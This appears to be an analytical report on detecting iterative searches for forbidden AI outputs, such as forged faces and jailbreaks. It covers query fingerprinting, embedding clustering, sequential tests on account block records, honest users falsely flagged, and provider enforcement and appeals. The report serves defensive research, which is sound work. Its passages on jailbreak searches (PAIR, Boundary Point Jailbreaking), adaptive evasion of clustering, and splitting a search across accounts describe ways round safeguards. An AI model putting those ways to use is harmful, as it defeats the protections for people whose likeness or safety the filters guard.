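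Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the image looking almost the same, but someone revising prompts to forge a photo can change the hair, lighting and background between attempts. Human searches should therefore be harder to link than the automated ones these detectors were built for. The detection figures for automated searches don't apply to human ones, because human edits aren't random noise.

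### The shape and order of a search

The pattern of links between queries can also reveal a search. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and analyzes the resulting graph. An automated attack typically tries several variations on one picture, then moves to a better starting point and varies that, so its graph branches like a tree, whereas harmless queries form random clumps. Against a search adapted to evade similarity checks, the method cut the success rate to 4.08%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. The same kind of search succeeded 77.63% of the time against the fingerprint detector.

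An EFIT-V search would produce much the same tree, because each round varies the face chosen in the previous round. A novelist refining an invented face would also produce one, so the tree's shape can show that someone is searching, but not whether their goal is forbidden.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also uses the order of the queries. Its detector groups similar pictures, then tests statistically whether the classifier's scores for them depend on earlier scores in the series. In an attack they usually do, because the attacker chooses each query based on previous answers. Stills from a security camera may look just as similar, but their scores don't depend on earlier ones in this way.

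The researchers tried this on 100 sequences of camera stills, using two versions of the detector, one tuned for small pictures and one for larger ones. Both versions flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the camera sequences. The fingerprint detector at its default settings flagged all 100 camera sequences in one test and 96 in the other. However, the order-based method needs at least 15 similar queries, and on average it took 20 to detect an attack on small pictures and 45 on larger ones.

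For a protected face, the direction in which the scores move might be more useful than their dependence on each other. A forger's pictures should get closer to the registered face over time, while a novelist who has just been blocked has a reason to make pictures that look less like it. The published test doesn't use direction, and none of these studies tried it on people.

### Clustering requests to a language model

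Text is harder to link than near-identical photographs because people can ask for the same thing in completely different words. Thousands of honest users also ask similar questions every day. A detector for language models therefore has to compare meanings and then decide whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built for cyberattacks split across accounts does both, and Sabolić and colleagues adapted it to detect people or programs that keep revising one forbidden request. The adapted version works as follows:

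1. A classifier judges the new query alone, as a stateless filter would.
2. The program computes an embedding of the query, this time based on its meaning.
3. It compares this embedding with the average of each existing cluster. The query joins the most similar cluster if the similarity is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
4. Once a cluster contains five different queries, a second language model judges up to eight of them together, beginning with any that the first classifier blocked.
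5. If the second model considers the group harmful, the program blocks the cluster and every query that joins it later.

Comparing a query with cluster averages takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier query. The original monitor also calls its second model only when a request looks fairly suspicious by itself or when the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions. In simulated traffic, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

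That monitor had a moderate advantage in detection. In Brown and colleagues' test, which had 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the split-up attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate.

Clustering made a much bigger difference to searches that revise one request. Sabolić and colleagues tested it on 35 forbidden requests, most of which they chose because they were difficult for automated searches. One search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evolves text to put in front of the request. Another, PAIR, has a language model rewrite that text after each block. They also had a language model write up to 4,800 separate attempts without learning from earlier ones. The table shows how many of the requests eventually got through.

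| Unmodified search | First classifier alone | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Separate attempts, no learning | 60% | 11% |

Limiting feedback does little against blind retries (the last row). Clustering helps because the attempts resemble each other whether or not the attacker learns anything from them. But when attackers adapted their searches to the clustering, their success rate returned to between 97% and 100%.

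The combined system blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times the 0.35% that the first classifier blocked alone. Sabolić and colleagues think the rates would be at least this high in a real service, because they had removed borderline requests from the harmless traffic. They also thought that better instructions for the second model might reduce the errors. Still, 3.5% is 70 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's newer text filter flagged. If 100 queries in a million were forbidden, a system with this error rate would wrongly block about 35,000 harmless queries to catch at most 100 forbidden ones.

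Those mistakes would fall repeatedly on some users, while most others may never notice the system. A blocked cluster stays blocked, so someone whose ordinary question falls into it will keep being refused, even after rewording it slightly.

A lower similarity threshold puts more unrelated queries into large clusters, which raises the false-positive rate, while a higher one splits a search into many small clusters that the second model never checks, so the search goes undetected. Waiting for larger clusters before checking them reduces calls to the second model but hardly changes the false-positive rate.

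### A search that fills a cluster of five

Suppose the image service clusters its finished pictures in the same way, using an embedding that reflects how alike two faces look, and a forger makes one picture at a time. The similarities in this example are invented, but the rules are the ones Sabolić and colleagues used.

| Picture | Most similar cluster | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | Starts cluster A |
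| 2 | A | 0.74 | Joins A, now two pictures |
| 3 | A | 0.52 | Too different, starts cluster B |
| 4 | A | 0.68 | Joins A, now three |
| 5 | A | 0.81 | Joins A, now four |
| 6 | B | 0.63 | Joins B, now two |
| 7 | A | 0.79 | Joins A, now five |

The service holds back picture 7 while the second model checks the five pictures in cluster A. If the model classifies the group as harmful, the forger doesn't get picture 7 or any later picture that joins A. The forger keeps any of pictures 1 to 6 that the first filter allowed.

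If the model allows the group, the cluster grows until the next review. After a review at *n* pictures, the next comes at *n* + 5 or 2*n* + 1, whichever is larger, so the reviews happen at 5, 11, 23, 47 and 95 pictures, and so on. A cluster of 1,000 pictures would need eight reviews.

Judging pictures together can be more accurate than judging them separately. In the earlier model of a filter with a noisy score, a likeness one standard deviation over the threshold passes 15.9% of the time. If the filter's errors on five such pictures are independent, averaging their scores shrinks the error by a factor of √5, and the chance that the average falls below the threshold is only 1.3%. The forger needs just one picture that scores too low, but the cluster also includes the blocked attempts, which show what the forger was trying to make.

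Averaging doesn't correct an error that all five pictures share, such as when the filter consistently misclassifies one kind of picture. It can also come too late, because the first filter has already classified four pictures by the time the fifth arrives, and there is an even chance that it let at least one through. With a miss rate of 1%, that chance is only 3.9%. Clustering is therefore better at stopping a long search against a good filter than at preventing an early lucky result against a weak one.

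The same averaging could help the novelist, whose invented face may have been blocked because of a chance error in one score. But the published system refuses a query if either the first classifier or the cluster check flags it, so the cluster check can't undo a block by the first classifier.

### Would it catch a person?

The detectors differ greatly in how soon they could detect a human search. The next table assumes that every face in an EFIT-V search goes to the detector, that the detector can link all of them, and that none are duplicates. This comparison is an inference, because none of these detectors has been tested on such a search.

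| Method | Earliest query it could flag | Round of an EFIT-V search |
|---|---|---|
| Matching fingerprints | 2nd | 1st |
| Clusters of five | 5th | 1st |
| Order of the scores | 15th | 2nd |
| Distance to 50 earlier queries | 51st | 7th |

A detector that needs 50 earlier queries would miss many human searches. The fastest group in the Kent trials saw only about 40 faces. The order-based test needs 15 queries, so someone making one picture per prompt would have to write 15 prompts, and few ordinary users write that many for one image. Most of these searches are long enough to form a cluster of five.

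The review schedule works less well when a person runs the search. If all the faces in an EFIT-V search joined one cluster, the fourth review would come in about the sixth or seventh round, and the fifth would come in about the twelfth or later. In a ten-round search, the second model would examine the early faces several times but never check the last few rounds, which should contain the best likenesses. A service could avoid this gap by reviewing small clusters more often, or whenever new pictures move closer to a protected face.

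Variety is a bigger obstacle to linking queries. Users who collect traits from different faces, as many of Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers did, might scatter their pictures over several clusters. Written edits can change even more at once. No study here measured how far apart successive human edits are in an embedding, so it isn't clear how many would pass a similarity threshold of 0.6.

A forger can describe the protected person in many ways, but every successful picture has to show the same face. Clustering finished pictures should therefore work better as the search approaches its target, even if the prompts have little in common. Clustering outputs helps less with text, because two useful answers to a forbidden question may be worded differently.

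The closest evidence about human attackers comes from a two-month exercise by Brown and colleagues. Six people tried to get AI agents to complete hacking tasks that the test policy prohibited, and made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Although they could see how the monitor scored and grouped their requests, they tended to reuse variants of the same attack after changing names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

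As a conversation went on, the share of harmful requests flagged rose at first and then stopped increasing. The exercise suggests that people do leave queries that can be linked, but these attackers averaged more than 16,000 attempts each. A forger who needs 40 pictures leaves far fewer queries to link.

Ordinary users also submit series of similar queries when they revise their prompts. Between a quarter and a half of the sets of revised story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues traced would have reached five prompts if the detector had linked every prompt in the set. If the image service counted pictures instead of prompts, a user would reach five with their second grid of four.

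So a small cluster size makes it possible to notice short human searches, but the second model must still decide which of them are harmful. It could misjudge the novelist. Sabolić and colleagues told their second model that many slight variations on a harmful request are a classic sign of an attack. A novelist whose portraits keep getting blocked produces much the same record, and the model receives the blocked ones first. It would need to compare the faces with the protected person's rather than treat persistence as proof of bad intent.

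### Strangers in the same cluster

A detector that ignores accounts can also mistake several people for one. If five users separately asked for a portrait of a grey-haired judge, their requests would together fill a cluster. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to reduce this risk in a system that has no account data. They wanted to catch people who split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions that may have little obvious in common.

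Their system embeds each request with two models. They trained the first to place the parts of the same harmful plan close together, even when the parts concern different subjects. Used alone, this model could make harmless users with related interests look like a coordinated group, so the system also uses a general-purpose embedding model that they left unchanged. On a test set drawn from 3.62 million requests, the system caught more than 76% of the harmful plans with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

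That rate is far below the clustering system's 3.5%, but the two groups used different traffic and looked for different behaviour. Sun and colleagues didn't test people who keep revising one request, but their result suggests that training a model to link harmful requests may produce fewer false alarms than relying on general similarity.

Account information could distinguish unrelated users more directly, since five portraits from one user in ten minutes are more likely to be part of a search than five portraits from five users in a month. However, it would also link the record of a search to a person, and a forger with several accounts would still look like several unrelated users.

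### What the service has to keep

Recognizing similar pictures takes fairly little storage. A fingerprint takes up about 1.6 kilobytes, and *Blacklight* estimates that a million of them need 2 gigabytes. Facebook's moderation systems handle 300 million pictures a day, according to the paper, which would require about 600 gigabytes of fingerprints daily. A face embedding of 512 numbers, at four bytes each, would take up roughly as much space as a fingerprint.

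Searching the records can take more resources than storing them. *Blacklight* tested the older account-based detector with a million small pictures in a single history, and each new query took 12 seconds to check. Its own detector took 4 to 8 milliseconds. Brown and colleagues found that, with clustering, both the stored data and the number of comparisons per query grow with the number of clusters. Sabolić and colleagues didn't measure storage, delays or the computation used by the second model, so the resources needed to run their version on a large service are unknown.

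The privacy risk depends on what the records contain. Chen and colleagues chose to store encodings partly because keeping users' pictures for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Fingerprints made with a one-way function reveal even less than encodings. Face embeddings are more sensitive because they are designed for recognizing people. A service that stored one for every picture could create a searchable record of its users' friends and relatives.

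The second model also needs stored queries to judge, so the clustering system keeps up to 256 per cluster, including queries from people who did nothing wrong. Sabolić and colleagues built another version in which the second model receives only short summaries of the requests, and it also reduced the success of unmodified Boundary Point Jailbreaking to zero. An image service could store written descriptions in the same way, but a description may leave out the details that make a face recognizable.

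Deleting records sooner protects users and saves space, but it also removes the evidence needed to link queries. *Blacklight* assumes a service will clear its history every day or two, which is long enough to catch a program sending thousands of queries in an afternoon. Someone who made 40 pictures over a month would usually have only two or three in a two-day history, too few to form a cluster of five. To catch that person, the service would have to keep records of everyone's pictures for weeks.

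## Judging an account by its record of blocks

A service can track a user for weeks by storing only the filter's decisions, not the pictures. Each decision changes the odds that the user is searching for something forbidden, and the service can keep a running total of those changes for each account. Unlike query clustering, this method doesn't compare the content of queries.

### Adding up the verdicts

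The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War for factory inspectors deciding whether to accept a batch of goods after testing as few items as possible. His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations for a series of results. After each result, it adds to a running total the logarithm of how many times as likely that result is under one explanation as under the other.

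Suppose the filter blocks 0.35% of an ordinary user's outputs, the rate at which the first classifier in the study by Sabolić and colleagues blocked harmless queries. Suppose also that it blocks half of a searcher's outputs, which is purely an assumption. Each verdict then changes the total by

block: ln(0.5 / 0.0035) = +4.96

pass: ln(0.5 / 0.9965) = −0.69

The service acts when the total reaches ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. At that point, the record is a million times more likely to come from a searcher than from an ordinary user. Here is how one searcher's total might grow:

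| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass | Block | Pass | Block | Pass | Block | Block |
| Total | −0.69 | 4.27 | 3.58 | 8.54 | 7.85 | 12.82 | 17.78 |

A searcher's total takes about 7.5 queries on average to reach the threshold of 13.8. The total rises by an average of 0.5 × 4.96 − 0.5 × 0.69, or 2.14, per query. Dividing 13.8 by 2.14 gives only about 6.5 queries because it ignores that the last block usually takes the total well past the threshold.

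An ordinary user has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching the threshold, however many queries they make. This follows from Ville's inequality. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) applies the same theorem to audits of AI providers, to limit the chance that an auditor will ever accuse a provider that reports its model's outputs faithfully.

The guarantee for users holds only if the filter blocks every honest person at the same low rate and its mistakes are independent, and neither condition is likely to be met.

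### Honest users with many blocks

Some people work on subjects that a filter easily mistakes for forbidden ones. A nurse may ask what dose of a drug is fatal, a crime novelist may describe a killing, and a security worker may ask whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. If the filter blocks 20% of such a person's harmless outputs, their total rises by an average of 0.2 × 4.96 − 0.8 × 0.69, or 0.44, per query and reaches the threshold after about 31 queries.

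The total drifts upwards for anyone whose personal block rate is above about 12%, so the test eventually flags all of them. The table uses the simple formula, which ignores the overshoot.

| Share of the user's outputs blocked | Average change per query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | −0.67 | At most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching the threshold |
| 5% | −0.41 | At most a 1.4% chance |
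| 10% | −0.12 | At most a 34% chance |
| 15% | +0.16 | Reaches it after about 87 queries |
| 20% | +0.44 | Reaches it after about 31 queries |
| 50% | +2.14 | Reaches it after about 6.5 queries |

A higher threshold wouldn't solve this. If the service waited for odds of a billion to one, the user with a 20% block rate would reach the threshold after about 47 queries instead of 31.

These users could easily outnumber the searchers. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a searcher and one in 1,000 to an honest person with a 20% block rate. If they all stay active long enough, about ten of every eleven accounts the test flags will belong to honest people.

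Security workers are the best-documented case. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on its Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and can create friction for harmless users. If a security worker's block rate rose in the same proportion, from 2% to 20%, this test would go from almost never flagging them to flagging them within an afternoon.

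Honest users also get blocked several times in a row. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI advises people with a permitted request to try again with a narrower scope. The advice is sensible, but a filter that misjudged the first version may misjudge the next two for the same reason. The test would count this one mistake as three separate pieces of evidence, and three blocks in a row are enough to reach 13.8.

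Companies therefore need to measure false alarms per person or per session as well as per query. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set trigger an alarm, because one false alarm can interrupt honest work. Sessions in its test set averaged about 19 scored pieces of text. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, about 17% of harmless sessions of that length would have at least one.

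A company can also test its detector on particular kinds of heavy user. *Let Them Steal* (2026) does this for a system that detects attempts to copy a language model, using simulated medical sessions of 50 queries each. No session triggered the detector, but for students asking rapid questions before an exam, the 95th percentile of the suspicion score was 0.57, just below the threshold of 0.6. These sessions were simulated, and real users such as nurses may be less predictable.

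### Allowing for different kinds of user

The test could instead assume that block rates vary among honest users. Suppose 99% have a rate of 0.35% and the other 1% have a rate of 20%. The service doesn't know which group a user belongs to, so it compares the searcher explanation with a weighted average of the two honest ones.

This makes a few early blocks much weaker evidence that someone is a searcher. Under the original test, three blocks and one pass are about 1.5 million times more likely to come from a searcher than from an ordinary user. Under the new test, the ratio is only about 980, because the record could easily belong to someone in the 1%. The chance that the test ever flags a person with a 20% block rate falls from near certainty to at most one in 10,000.

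However, the test now takes about 41 queries, instead of 6.5, to flag a searcher. The fastest group in the Kent trials finished their faces after seeing about 40, so a forger working as quickly might have a usable likeness before the service reacted.

This model still doesn't help the novelist whose invented face is so close to a registered one that the filter blocks half the versions. The searcher in the example has the same block rate, so the service can't tell the two apart from their records, however long it waits. A person or a program would have to look at the pictures.

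### Searchers with few blocks

The test can also fail to flag a real searcher. The filter allows the forger's harmless early pictures and any false negatives, so they don't count toward a cap on blocked queries. In this test, each one counts as evidence of innocence and lowers the total by 0.69, so twenty of them cancel out almost three blocks.

Harmless use of the same account has a similar effect. If only a tenth of a user's requests are forbidden and the filter blocks half of those, the user's overall block rate is about 5%. According to the table, that user has at most a 1.4% chance of ever reaching the threshold.

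*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports a related problem with a detector that reads a user's most recent queries, always fewer than 100. As the share of harmless queries rose, a larger proportion of the detector's flags were wrong. A version that kept the most suspicious queries from the user's whole history did better, because harmless queries couldn't push them out. Both versions read the queries themselves, so they need more than a list of verdicts.

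A service that keeps only a running total for each account can stop users from building up credit by never letting the total fall below zero. Someone who uses the service innocently for a year and then starts a search still begins from zero. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method of this kind, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954.

But resetting the total also removes the lifetime guarantee. With the same threshold, the test would falsely flag ordinary users no more than about once per million queries, which could still mean 100 accounts a day on a service that handles 100 million queries a day. The nurse with a 5% block rate would probably never have reached the threshold under Wald's version, but would eventually reach it with resets.

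Someone can also divide a search among several accounts. Under the original test, an account needs at least three blocks to reach the threshold, so accounts with two blocks each would stay below it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies a similar problem in attempts to copy a model. Each of the attacker's accounts sends only as many queries as a typical honest one, so any evidence lies in the relationships between accounts, which separate totals for each account don't measure.

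### Choosing a response

An account's total number of blocks can be misleadingly high or low, so what the service does when an account reaches the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. A warning does little harm to an honest user and may be enough to stop someone who was drifting towards a forbidden result. However, a determined forger will also learn from the warning that the service is counting blocks, which gives them another reason to change accounts.

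A delay gives the service time to run a slower, more accurate check. An honest user waits longer but still gets the picture if it passes. The service can therefore impose a delay at a fairly low total, such as the one that an ordinary user has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching. Under the original test, a searcher would reach that total after three or four queries.

A stricter filter on the account works well against borderline content. In the earlier model of a filter with a noisy score, tightening the threshold by one standard deviation raises the average number of attempts needed to get a likeness just over the line past the filter from six to about 44.

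The stricter filter also creates new evidence against honest users. Suppose a novelist's harmless pictures score, on average, one standard deviation below the normal threshold. The normal filter blocks 15.9% of them, and the stricter one blocks 50%, which makes the novelist's record identical to the searcher's. To avoid this, the service should count only blocks that the normal filter would also have made.

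Human review is slower and costs more, but a reviewer can see whether a series of portraits is approaching the protected face or moving away from it. The service has to keep at least some pictures for the reviewer, which gives up part of the privacy advantage of storing only verdicts. It could limit the loss by keeping pictures only from accounts whose totals were already high.

Suspension ends the search on that account, but it does more damage than any other response when the service is wrong. It therefore makes sense to have a reviewer confirm it first, whatever the account's total of blocks.

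### How providers treat repeated violations

Large AI companies already judge accounts by their history, and they generally consider more than the number of blocks. Microsoft scores customers of its Azure cloud service on how often their requests and outputs contain harmful material, how severe that material is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards raise the score.

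Azure customers can get a similar score, from 0 to 1, for each of their own users. Microsoft calculates it by weighting and combining results from small classifiers, language models and other sources. Microsoft advises customers to check the score against other information before slowing or suspending a user's access.

OpenAI runs slower checks on some accounts that have recently made many risky biology or cybersecurity requests. For a time, these checks can apply to every request the user sends to certain models, even on unrelated subjects, and new risky activity extends the period. A week of legitimate testing could therefore slow down a security worker's other work too.

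For developers who build products on its models, OpenAI describes several steps:

1. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
2. For an individual user who may be breaking the rules, it can hold back the response while it runs extra checks.
3. If it is highly confident that the user broke the rules, it blocks that user's identifier.
4. If the organization's risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model.

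The identifier is a code that the developer assigns to each user. If the developer supplies it, OpenAI may suspend only the searcher, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organization's access to its most capable cybersecurity models because of one searcher.

In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic says it may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, then restore the normal settings after a period with few or no violations. If it counts later violations with the more sensitive filter, it may record violations that the normal filter would not have flagged. Anthropic warns developers based on thresholds for their entire account, and advises them to warn, slow down or suspend their own repeat offenders.

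The rules for image generators are less detailed. Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use* lists repeated attempts to produce prohibited content as an example of abuse, so a user can lose access even if the filter stopped every attempt. Midjourney moderators can warn, time out or block a user, and the company allows each person only one account. Google can restrict a user's whole Google account, as well as their access to its AI products, for repeated violations of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

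### Reviews and appeals

Several of these companies use human reviewers in enforcement. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how trained staff examine flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional and historical discussions of violence from real planning, which should help the crime novelist. If the reviewers confirm a serious violation, OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts. Microsoft's Azure reviews are automated by default, and employees step in when the automated system's confidence is too low or the system is unavailable.

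All these companies except Midjourney describe a way to appeal, but an appeal can't always undo the damage quickly. OpenAI lets users contest warnings, suspensions and closures, but it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, and reporting a mistaken block with the thumbs-down button doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on an account. Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than usual. Its banned users can still log in to delete their accounts or export their data, though the type of violation may limit how much they can export. According to Microsoft's *Account suspension*, a permanently suspended user forfeits all licences, subscriptions and account balances.

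Anthropic publishes figures on how often appeals against bans succeed. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. The January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026.

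The number of reversals was therefore about 3% of the number of appeals in early 2025 and nearly 11% a year later. Some of the appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. The latest total can also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported region or breaking the terms of service, so the figures can't show how often a record of blocks led to a mistaken ban.

The reversals also don't show how many bans were mistaken overall. They amount to only 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, but about 97% of banned users may never have appealed. If uncontested bans were wrong as often as contested ones, well over a million people would have lost their accounts by mistake. The real number is probably much lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.
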